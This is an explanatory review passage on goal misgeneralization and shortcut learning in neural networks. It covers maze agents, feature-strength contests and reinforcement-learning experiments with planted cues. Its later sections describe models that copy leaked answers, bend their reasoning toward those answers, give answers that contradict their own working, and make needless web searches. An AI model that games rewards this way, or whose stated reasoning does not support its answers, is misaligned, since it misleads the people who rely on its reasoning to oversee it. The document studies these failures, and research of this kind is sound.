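With returns scaled from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.02, ordinary training can accept a policy that loses all of the return in 2% of training levels. Under minimax regret, the policy can lose at most 0.02 in any level, however rare. This bound does not depend on α or on the proxy goal, so designers don't need to guess the proxy goal. The bound is weaker when the agent sees only part of a level, because two levels may look the same to the agent but have no single policy that is best in both.

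Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimized the agent's return instead of maximizing regret. It filled its stock with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. In most runs of the corner maze, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable. The agents received almost no useful feedback and did badly even in easy levels. An unsolvable maze has zero regret because no policy can earn anything in it, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing one, provided its regret estimates are accurate.

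### How well does the method work in practice?

Theorem 2 assumes an ideal adversary. To test how close existing methods come to that ideal, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of the corner maze and the keys-and-chests game, along with the maze in which the cheese usually lies on a dish. They compared ordinary training with two methods that approximate minimax regret. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps, so it can produce many variants of a rare, informative level.

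With ordinary training, agents learned the proxy goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of the training levels were counterexamples. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. The regret-based methods needed fewer counterexamples. All of them learned the intended goal in the corner maze with 1%, and some needed even fewer. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they calculated by solving each level. It then performed well in all three games at every tested share of counterexamples above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

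Exact regret, however, is practical to compute only in small games. Without it, the methods estimated regret by comparing the agent's current return in a level with the best return it had ever achieved there. This worked badly in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The counterexample levels have few chests, so the agent seldom achieves a high return in them by chance. The estimate of the best possible return therefore stays too low, and the adversary passes over the levels that would correct the agent.

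Prioritized replay can only keep levels it has come across, so it fails when counterexamples are very rare or absent. ACCEL had the same limit in the main experiments because the researchers did not let its edits turn an ordinary level into a counterexample. When they allowed edits that moved the cheese freely, ACCEL learned the intended goal even if the original training mix had no counterexamples. This still required the researchers to decide that the cheese's position was worth editing.

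The researchers also placed the cheese in 122 positions in one maze and tested a trained agent from each method on all of them. Some agents failed at certain positions although they did well elsewhere, so a good average score could hide these failures.

More ordinary training is a possible alternative, since it should reduce ε. In the dish maze with 1 counterexample in 1,000, agents did gradually stop pursuing the dish when training went beyond 200 million steps. With rarer counterexamples, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. (The regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because they also had to play levels to estimate regret.)

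The 1% threshold in the dish maze also depends on how the experimenters presented the cue. To make the dish more attractive as a cue, they encoded its position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position only once. When they encoded each position once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few counterexamples, so a threshold like this one is specific to the cue and how it is presented.

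### Two assumptions behind the method

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels once the method has identified them. A maze generator makes this easy, and simulators or learned models of the world may extend it to other tasks. The researchers also assume that some situations available before deployment are distinguishing, since otherwise the method has none to identify.

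They also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This is the harder assumption to accept outside a game because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, designers are most likely to specify the reward badly for unusual situations. Searching for high regret could make matters worse by concentrating training on the cases where the reward is wrong.

### From small agents to pretrained models

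All of these agents started from random weights. The CoinRun agent learned about coins only from levels in which the coin marked the end, so little in its training distinguished the two. A pretrained language model already has some grasp of what a coin is, and users can tell it to collect one. It may therefore be less likely than the game results suggest to confuse getting the coin with reaching the end of the level. But pretraining can also make a model more likely to use a shortcut. The image-rating model, for example, followed two of its four cues before any further training.

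An experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that prior knowledge and a clear instruction do not always prevent goal misgeneralization. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to work out simple sums such as x + y − 3 and to give the answer once it knew all the values. The prompt included ten examples, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask for before answering. When a test sum had no unknowns, the model often asked a needless question first, such as "What's 6?". The model learned only from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights, so the experiment does not show what fine-tuning would do.

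The argument behind Theorem 1 carries over to larger models, because it depends on how training scores a policy, not on the size of the network. But only experiments on pretrained models can show how rare counterexamples must be before such a model learns the wrong goal. The thresholds of 1%, 2% and 10% can't be used to predict this, since one of them changed within a single game when the experimenters made the dish less prominent.

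## When two cues predict the answer equally well, which one does a model learn?

In 2021, Scimeca and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures of squares, ellipses and triangles. The objects' shape, colour, size and orientation always varied together in the training images, so each feature alone predicted the label perfectly. For example, every object in one class might be small, red and square.

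The researchers tested a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on images that separated the features, and all three relied mainly on colour. The feedforward network and the transformer used colour almost exclusively, while the convolutional network also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was removed from the cues, the networks relied mainly on size. On photographs of faces, they used ethnicity more than gender, and gender more than age. These rankings held across repeated runs.

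### Simplicity and availability

Scimeca and colleagues attributed the ranking to how simple each cue is to compute. They trained convolutional networks of different sizes on one feature at a time and looked for the smallest that could fit the labels. Fitting colour required about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were too few for orientation.

Their explanation relies on earlier theoretical work about random networks. If someone sets a network's weights at random, the probability that it computes a particular function f falls steeply with the complexity of f:

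$$p(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. Far more weight settings therefore compute a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*. To test this, Scimeca and colleagues took networks that already relied on one feature, disturbed their weights and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that used colour went back to colour even after large disturbances, while those that used another feature tended to switch to colour.

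The explanation is somewhat circular. The researchers measured a cue's simplicity by how small a network could learn it, so the explanation comes close to the claim that networks learn whatever is easy for them to learn. The measurement is still useful because it was made on each cue separately, yet it matched which cue networks learned when the cues competed. However, this was a small test with only four cues.

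In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and Fel (2023) distinguish two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label, and its *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input. A model may rely on a highly available feature even when a less available one predicts the label better.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, describe a mechanism that could produce this. In a standard mathematical approximation of network training, the labels break down into patterns, and the error on pattern i shrinks at its own rate:

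$$\text{remaining error}_i = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\times \text{initial error}_i$$

Here t is training time, η is the learning rate, and λ_i depends on the network and the data. When ηt = 1, a pattern with λ = 4 has 2% of its error left and a pattern with λ = 1 has 37%. For linear networks, Lim and colleagues proved that a cue shared by a large cluster of examples has a larger λ, so the network learns it sooner. The cue also keeps more influence after training, as long as the examples within a cluster vary.

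In most of the image datasets, the cue agreed with the label 95% of the time, which made it less predictive than the intended feature, but it was still more available by the paper's measure. The proofs cover only linear networks, and the evidence for larger networks is experimental.

### A strength score for each feature

A 2026 study ran the same kind of experiment on a language model, at a much larger scale. The researchers chose 37 features that a passage of text can have or lack. Some were superficial, such as being in Spanish or in capital letters, and others concerned content, such as containing a false claim or giving harmful advice.

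In one contest, every training passage labelled X was Spanish code and every passage labelled Y was English prose. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to predict the label, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model labelled the new passages by language. In the reverse contest, the training passages were English code and Spanish prose. The researchers could build contests for 663 pairs of features and ran each pair in both directions, for 1,326 contests in all.

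They measured the winning margin in log-odds. If feature A points to one label in a conflict passage and feature B to the other, the log-odds are

$$\ell = \ln\frac{P(\text{label that A points to})}{P(\text{label that B points to})}$$

The margin d(A, B) is the average of ℓ over the two kinds of conflict passage, and it is positive if the model follows A. The main finding is that one number per feature, its *feature strength* s, predicts the margin well:

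$$d(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the expected result. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 3 (invented numbers), the predicted margin would be 6, which means odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of the label that matches the language.

To test the formula, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs and predicted the winner of the missing pair. They were right for 92.4% of pairs. They were right for 96.5% when they used *probes*, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations while the model stays unchanged. The rankings were also consistent. When A beat B and B beat C, A beat C in 98.4% of cases with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

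A short calculation shows why probes should follow such a rule. Suppose feature A moves a passage's average activation by +**a** or −**a**, and feature B moves it by +**b** or −**b**. The two training classes then lie at **a** + **b** and −**a** − **b**, so the probe learns to measure position along the direction **a** + **b**. A conflict passage lies at **a** − **b**, and its score is

$$(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}) = \lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2$$

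When two cues predict the answer equally well, the model learns the one that moves its activations more, and a cue's strength is the square of that movement. This rule holds less closely in fine-tuning. For instance, a single planted word was a much stronger cue than its small effect on the average activation would suggest.

The language of a passage was among the strongest features, and so was "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, lying coincided with an emotional tone in training. The researchers then tested the model on a flat, factual-sounding passage whose false claims included that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The model gave it the label for unemotional, truthful text, at odds of about 270 to 1. A lie detector trained on examples with a similar coincidence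 could end up detecting tone instead of lies.

Size helped somewhat. In a model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning gave all of these safety-related features more strength, especially harmfulness.

### What can change the winner

Naming the intended feature in the prompt shifted fine-tuning towards that feature in the large majority of contests. In the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even for lying. Probes hardly shifted, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The instruction evidently changed the model's answer without much changing its internal representation of the text.

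The direction of the correlation can matter too. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. With sycophancy and hedging, which feature the model learned also depended on the direction. A single strength per feature can't explain these reversals. The calculation for probes gives the same margin in both directions, and probes showed almost no reversals. The researchers could not find out what causes the reversals in fine-tuning.

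They also added counterexamples, labelled according to the weaker feature. The number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training data. This may be why longer training helped in the dish maze even when their share was fixed, since the agents saw more counterexamples in total.

In a stronger version, the researchers added all the conflict passages of one kind to the training data and tested the model on the other kind. This made the model follow the intended feature in 69% of cases. The method failed systematically when the shortcut was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7, and most of those failures involved lying and similar behaviours.

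AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but they put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. Their main worry is the passages, most of which were written by one language model and checked by another. If the model that wrote them tended to add some other difference along with a feature, the feature's measured strength would include the effect of that difference. The broad ranking is more reliable than the result of any single contest because it reappeared in models from other developers.

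### How small can a cue be?

A model can learn to rely on a cue instead of the content even if the cue takes up almost none of the text. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a single date at a random place in every training text of one class but not the other. All the labels stayed correct, so the date and the content predicted the label equally well. They fine-tuned a model with LoRA, then added a date to all 25,000 test texts. The model put 24,686 of them in the class that had dates in training. When they planted the date in the other class instead, the model put 24,488 texts in that class. A model trained without planted dates divided the texts 14,003 to 10,997.

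In other runs, the researchers varied the *rank* of the LoRA matrices, which sets how many parameters training can adjust. They measured the gap in accuracy between test texts with the cue placed as in training and test texts without it. When half of the texts in one class carried a single date, higher ranks widened the gap. Accuracy on texts without the date hardly changed, so the larger adapters relied more on the date.

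When dates made up a tenth of each affected text, the trend reversed on film reviews. For the smallest model, the gap shrank from 20.1 percentage points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64. Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, suggests that a date changes the model's activations in roughly one direction, which even a rank-1 adapter can capture, whereas the meaning of a text needs several directions. A higher rank would then help the model learn the meaning, but only if enough training error remains after it learns the dates. He presents this as a consistent account and doesn't claim to have proved it.

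The gap is an imperfect measure of how much a model relies on the cue, however. A model that already classifies 95% of clean texts correctly can gain at most 5 points from the cue, even if it relies on it heavily. The model may therefore appear more robust at higher ranks partly because it classifies film reviews better. On a set of common-sense questions, the same small model's gap stayed close to 10 points at every rank. The test with a date in every text is more informative because its cue contradicts the content of some texts.

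The position of the dates made almost no difference, and country names or HTML tags also worked as cues. A larger model, with 24 billion parameters, still had a gap of 12.3 points on film reviews.

### Goals learned one after another

In all these experiments, each model learned from one set of ambiguous data. Developers usually train a model in several stages, and an earlier stage may affect which cue the model learns later. Brown and Young studied this with the maze agents described earlier, whose goal was an object of a certain colour and shape.

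The researchers trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which gave 108 agents. They trained another 190 agents with distractor objects. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including objects with colours and shapes that had never been a goal. Nothing in training had determined how an agent should choose between two such objects.

The choices were still fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, again as in chess, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

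On average, shape influenced the choices more than colour. The cross was the strongest feature and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. Colour mattered more for some combinations. An agent trained to reach a red cross chose crosses more often than red objects, but one trained to reach a red diamond chose red objects more often than diamonds.

Agents kept pursuing their early goals after training moved on to new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature had earned any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, which kept it from learning to value the new feature much. Agents trained on a red cross after another red object valued crosses much less than agents trained on the red cross alone.

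### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates how an agent's preferences develop without simulating the maze or the neural network.

It describes each object by a list φ with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. Ten hidden numbers, w, stand for what the agent has learned so far. A matrix S translates them into values for the features, and the value of an object is

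$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

S allows some features to gain value faster than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. The next step turns the value into a probability Π that the agent reaches the goal instead of wandering until time runs out:

$$\Pi = \frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}$$

To simulate training, the method adjusts w in small steps in whichever direction increases the objective

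$$J = \Pi + \tau h(\Pi), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The first term favours reaching the goal. The second favours some randomness, which keeps the value from growing without limit. The direction of each step is

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,\Pi(1-\Pi)\,S^{T}\phi$$

This becomes zero when v = 1/τ, so learning stops once the goal has that value. A second stage of training starts from the w that the first stage produced. Brown and Young chose S, τ and the starting value of w to match the observed choices as closely as possible. They fitted 57 numbers in total and used the same ones for all 298 agents. The fitted τ was 0.698, so a goal's value stops rising at about 1.43.

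A simplified example shows how this reproduces their findings. Suppose all values start at zero, training on one feature doesn't affect any other, and each stage runs until learning stops. The features of a goal then share any increase in value in proportion to their learning rates. In the fitted model, these rates are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross.

An agent trained only on a red cross learns a total value of 1.43, with 0.48 for red and 0.95 for cross. An agent trained first on a red diamond learns 0.80 for red and 0.63 for diamond. When it then trains on the red cross, red already contributes 0.80, so only 0.63 is left to learn. Red gains 0.21 of this and cross gains 0.42.

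| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

In the second row, diamond still has value after a stage in which it earned nothing, and cross has less than half the value it would have had alone. Psychologists call the second effect *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a bell predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the bell. Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of such learning.

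The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs where the agent had a clear preference. That is nearly as good as the chess-style scores, which require watching the agent make other choices. The comparison slightly favors the model because this figure comes from the data used to fit it, but the error rose only slightly for agents left out of the fitting. Parameters fitted only to agents with one stage of training also gave useful predictions for agents with two.

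A version that ignored the first stage reached only 77.28%, so training history matters. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that treated both goals as learned at the same time reached 87.10%. This suggests either that order effects are small or that the model doesn't yet capture them well.

### Is it colour or shape?

The finding that shape outweighs colour seems to contradict a result from Langosco and colleagues, whose agent, trained in a maze to reach a yellow line, preferred a yellow gem to a red line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) had already investigated that result by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze.

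The researchers first noticed a flaw in the original game. Shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

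The likely reason is how a computer stores colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on red has trouble seeing a green line and heads for the gem, while one that relies on green can see both objects and may choose by shape. Training favours neither channel, so which one the agent uses can depend on the random seed.

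To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. Across agents, the preference between a green line and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between a yellow gem and a red line. Channels therefore explain much but not all of the apparent preference for colour. One agent preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

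The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Brown and Young used different shapes, a different network and goals whose colours occupied at most one channel, so their agents did not face the same choice between channels. "Colour" and "shape" are categories that people use, and their strength as cues depends on how the input encodes them. Neither maze provides enough evidence to claim that agents generally prefer one or the other.

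Because the seed can matter this much, the red-diamond agent's preference for red might not recur with another seed. Brown and Young saw it in a single run. Some exceptions are so rare that finding them would take a very large number of runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

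### How far can researchers predict the winner?

Researchers can predict fairly well which feature will win if they have already measured both in other contests and one is much stronger. They may not need to measure them in the same model. In the feature-strength study, the ranking from fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B correlated at 0.82 to 0.92 with the rankings in four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The ranking also carried over from labels to behaviour. For example, when the researchers trained a model to write cheerfully for one class of passage and gloomily for the other, the tone followed the feature that had won the labelling contest, as long as that contest had not been close.

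The result is much less predictable when two features have similar strengths. About 40% of the fine-tuning runs with such pairs ended with a model that gave nearly every passage the same label and used neither feature. In other cases, retraining on the same data changed which feature the model used. Strengths measured from pairs of features also predicted the result less reliably when six features competed at once.

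For a feature that has not yet competed, researchers need another measurement. They can find the smallest network that learns it, as Scimeca and colleagues did, or estimate its availability with the method of Lim and colleagues. In a language model, they can measure how much the feature changes the activations just before the model answers. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.85 with strength in fine-tuning. All these methods require labelled examples of the feature, so they can't rank a cue researchers haven't thought of.

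## What do language models learn when a planted cue predicts the reward?

In the experiments where features competed, language models mostly learned from labelled examples. Reinforcement learning also shapes a model's reasoning and its calls to outside tools, so a planted cue can change how the model works as well as what it answers. Between August and October 2026, three research groups planted cues in reinforcement learning while keeping every reward correct. All three used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times and training makes the answers with above-average reward more likely.

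### When the right answer is always A

Mishra and colleagues took their problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. A language model wrote three wrong options for each problem, based on common mistakes in the working. This produced 1,266 training questions. The researchers trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using up to three random seeds each. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in a random position.

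After training in which the answer was always A, Llama 3.1-8B picked A on 94% of questions, up from 26%, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. If A was correct on a quarter of the test questions, always picking A would have scored 25%. The model scored 6 points higher and picked another letter on 6% of questions, so it seems to have been right nearly every time it didn't pick A. Qwen2.5-1.5B picked A on 99% of questions and scored 26%, compared with 67% for its control.

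The larger Qwen2.5 models remained highly accurate and rarely used the shortcut. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama 3.1-8B is slightly larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Different models began to favour A at different times, as did runs of the same model with different seeds.

The answer format used in training may have helped the models learn the shortcut. In the first stage, they answered with only a letter. In the second, they gave the letter and then their reasoning, and in the third, they reasoned first. In the first two stages, a model that needed to write out its working to solve a problem therefore couldn't do so before choosing a letter, but it could pick A without any working. The models might have learned the shortcut more slowly if they had been able to reason before answering from the start.

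### Right reasoning, wrong letter

One test problem asks how much more juice box C costs than juice box B. Box A costs 4 dollars, B costs 5 dollars more than A, and C costs 7 dollars more than A. After the confounded training, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that B costs 9 dollars and C costs 11, a difference of 2, which was option D. It then answered option A, which was 3.

Mishra and colleagues call this *reasoning–answer decoupling* and measured it in two ways. A numeric check compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and a language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the share of all test answers in which the reasoning was right but the letter was wrong, first by the numeric check and then by the judge. The last column shows the same models after further training on shuffled answers.

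| Model | Control | Confounded training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% / 11.4% | 28.6% / 42.7% | 17.8% / 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% / 5.7% | 19.3% / 65.9% | 0.0% / 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% / 2.5% | 1.7% / 5.4% | 0.0% / 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% / 2.2% | 15.6% / 29.1% | 1.2% / 11.1% |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the two measures differ by more than a factor of three. The numeric check misses correct reasoning that ends on some other number, while the judge may flag too many answers, since it also flagged 31% of those from the smallest Gemma control. The exact rate is uncertain, but both measures rose sharply in three of these four models.

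Decoupling, meaning correct working next to a wrong letter, helps show whether a model misgeneralized its goal. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the model can still do the intended task, and decoupling is direct evidence that it can. This evidence is missing for the smallest models. In Llama 3.2-1B, for example, the judge found decoupling in 14% of the control's answers and 11% after confounded training, so that model's failures could be arithmetic errors.

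Reinforcement learning may weaken the link between reasoning and answer even without a planted cue. In a separate part of the picture-rating study, Li and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning about one picture with its reasoning about another, then let it give a rating. This swap lowered the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's agreement with human ratings from 0.601 to 0.053, so its rating depended heavily on the reasoning. After the model had ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of pictures, the swap lowered its agreement only from 0.893 to 0.809. A trained 32-billion-parameter model still depended on its reasoning much more than the smaller trained model did, and its agreement fell from 0.819 to 0.393. In all these cases, the reward depended only on the final rating and its format, not on whether the rating followed from the reasoning.

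The option-A experiment had the same gap in its reward, but its control models rarely decoupled their answers from their calculations. Their training data had shuffled answers, so they had to use the calculation to find the right letter, which was unnecessary for models trained with A always correct.

A cue can also distort a model's reasoning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on hard mathematics problems and leaked the correct answer as each problem's ID number. Qwen2.5-3B learned to copy the number and failed when the researchers removed or changed it. In one example, the model made a mistake in its working that led to the number in the ID. Reading the reasoning would expose a model that works out one answer and gives another, but it is much less reliable when the reasoning contains errors that lead to the leaked answer. The researchers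 detected this more reliably by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. A model that already gives the rewarded answer after a few lines probably didn't need the rest of its reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used similar leaks and found the same early commitment to an answer.

A leaked answer is a stronger cue than the position of an option, because it stays informative as long as the leak is present. Wang and colleagues found that leaks in about a quarter of the training data were enough for a model to learn to use them. When they disguised the leaked number as a short calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, Qwen2.5-7B took longer to exploit it but still reached nearly the maximum reward.

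### Unrelated questions and retraining

The tendency to pick A sometimes extended beyond mathematics. Mishra and colleagues tested their models on 50 questions from MMLU, a broad exam, with ten each from biology, chemistry, computer science, formal logic and management. The Qwen2.5-1.5B controls picked A on 24–32% of the questions, while the models from the confounded training did so on 72–80%. One run of Qwen2.5-3B reached 82%. With only 50 questions, the margin of error for a single run can be up to 14 percentage points, but the increase is far larger than that.

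The researchers also asked the models to choose a career: earning money by killing people, or through honest work. They sampled each model 50 times. When killing was option A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it in 84% of samples after the confounded training, against 4% for the control. Anyone who saw only this result might conclude that the training had damaged the model's values. When the researchers swapped the two options, the model never chose killing, so it was following the letter. (This was a single prompt, and most of the larger models hardly ever chose the harmful option in either position.)

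To see whether the habit could be undone, the researchers trained the affected models for another 200 steps with the positions of the correct answers shuffled. Qwen2.5-3B stopped decoupling almost completely. Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered only in part, and two of its three runs still picked A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. The 1.5B model also still chose killing in 70% of samples when that was option A. This retraining penalizes the habit only on mathematics questions, so good accuracy on them doesn't show that the habit has disappeared on other tasks.

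### Needless web searches

Yang and colleagues planted cues that affected an agent's choice of tool. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, could search the web or run Python code. It trained on 1,000 questions, half of them factual, where search is useful, and half mathematical, where code is useful. In each run, the researchers attached one cue to every question of one kind. Three cues suggested searching: a made-up web-index label, a tag with the word REFERENCE, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The other three, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, suggested programming. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

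After training with the web-index label on factual questions, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of GSM8K problems that carried the label and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. This difference of 39.2 percentage points was the largest in the study, compared with 1.4 points for the control, which was trained without cues. Accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers would hardly have revealed the needless searches.

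The instruction about answer tags, by contrast, raised searches on GSM8K by only 9.5 points but lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%. Even if every extra search had led to a wrong answer, that would explain only 9.5 points of the 11.8-point drop. Either the cue also changed something else in how the agent worked, or part of the drop is noise.

The programming cues had no comparable effect. When the researchers attached them to mathematics problems in training and to factual questions in the test, Python use rose by at most 5.2 points, about as much as in the control for the same cue.

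Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence, concluding that a cue becomes tied to a tool only if the agent has learned to use that tool well. In the control run, accuracy on factual test questions rose from about 25% to 55%, while accuracy on the harder mathematics problems stayed between 56% and 58%. But by these figures, the factual questions differed in how much the agent improved, since the trained agent was no better at them than at mathematics.

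Improvement might matter because the cue predicted the type of question and became associated with a tool only through the agent's own behaviour. All the factual questions carried the label, so as training made the agent search more on them, the same updates could also strengthen searching in response to the label. If the agent's use of Python on mathematics hardly changed, training had little opportunity to associate a programming cue with Python.

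The programming cues might also have been weaker for some other reason. To check, the researchers swapped the cues, putting programming cues on factual questions and search cues on mathematics. The table shows the range, in percentage points, of changes in needless tool use when the cue was present.

| Training questions with the cue | Cue suggests the right tool | Cue suggests the other tool |
|---|---|---|
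| Factual (accuracy rose) | +7.7 to +39.2 searches | 0.0 to +3.5 searches |
| Mathematics (accuracy flat) | −0.3 to +5.2 Python calls | −1.2 to +2.2 Python calls |

Improvement alone was evidently not enough to cause needless searches, because a programming cue on factual questions produced few of them. The cue's meaning also mattered, even though the untrained agent almost never searched when given a search cue. Pretraining may have left a weak association between such labels and searching, which reinforcement learning then strengthened.

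The evidence for competence is weaker than the table suggests. It depends on comparing the two cells in the middle column, which differ in the tool, the subject and the test questions as well as in how much the agent improved. Each condition also had only one training run.

### Rewarding the choice of tool

A correct answer earned full reward however many needless searches the agent had made along the way. Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each unnecessary tool call. A language model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question, the name of the tool and what the agent had typed into it, and judged whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. The total reward was

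$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,u$$

where r_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the number of calls that the judge considered unnecessary.

With this reward, the cues raised the search rate on mathematics problems by no more than 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy on GSM8K problems with a cue was about 92%. This is surprising because the training still contained no mathematics problems with a search cue. The judge could penalize searches on plain mathematics problems, but it never scored a problem where the cue conflicted with the right choice of tool.

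The agent may have learned to consider whether a question needs a search, or it may have learned to search less in general. Either would explain its near-zero search rates on mathematics. Its search rate and accuracy on factual questions, where searching is useful, would help distinguish the two. The method also requires a judge that can identify when a tool is necessary, which is easy when an agent searches the web to do a sum but harder when it is debugging a large program.

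### Learning the skill and the cue together

In the option-A experiment, a model could earn the full reward for correctness by following the cue alone. The cues that Li and colleagues added to their picture-rating prompts were not enough to earn the full reward, so a model could earn more by also learning to judge pictures.

Without any cue in the prompt, the untrained model's agreement with human ratings was 0.613, while the models trained with the letters A and B or the length of the prompt as a cue reached about 0.82, as did their controls. These trained models still followed the cue when it was present. All four correlated models beat their controls by 0.026 to 0.069 when the cues were aligned with quality, and did worse than their controls when the cues were reversed.

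When the researchers reversed the statement about a picture's source, the agreement of the model trained with that cue fell to −0.027, or practically none. Telling this model that the same picture came from a good source instead of a bad one raised its rating by 1.36 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.235 points before training. The model also seems to have learned less about pictures, since it scored 0.781 without the cue, while its control scored 0.821.

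### Does competence protect a model?

The first two experiments seem to conflict on how competence affects shortcut learning. Some of the more capable models resisted the option-A shortcut, while the tool-using agent learned a shortcut only for the task on which it had improved. "Competence" may refer here to two different things, what a model can do before the confounded training and what it learns during that training.

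The mathematics of GRPO gives a reason to expect them to act differently. Suppose the model answers a question G times, and k of those answers earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update for that question is the difference between the average directions that favour right and wrong answers, multiplied by

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

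σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With eight answers, it is 0.5 if four are right, 0.33 if seven are right and 0 if all eight are right.

In the option-A training, a model with a 95% chance of solving a question would get all eight answers right about 66% of the time and learn nothing from them. A model with a 60% chance would do so less than 2% of the time, so nearly every question would push it towards whatever its right answers had in common, including the letter A. A model that always picks A also gets every answer right, so its updates stop too. Training can therefore end with the model either solving the problems or picking A, and a model that starts close to one of these gets little push towards the other.

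*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirms part of this account. The researchers collected 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. When they trained on these problems alone, the reward signal vanished, and the remaining updates mostly kept the model close to its starting point.

This could explain why the larger Qwen2.5 models resisted, and is at least compatible with the collapse of Llama 3.1-8B. Even at 82% accuracy, a model would answer correctly all eight times on only about a fifth of questions if they were all equally hard for it. Accuracy in the letter-only stage was probably lower. But the formula assumes that each answer earns either 0 or 1, and Mishra and colleagues also rewarded the correct format, so some updates could continue. They warn against predicting a model's susceptibility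 from its accuracy before training.

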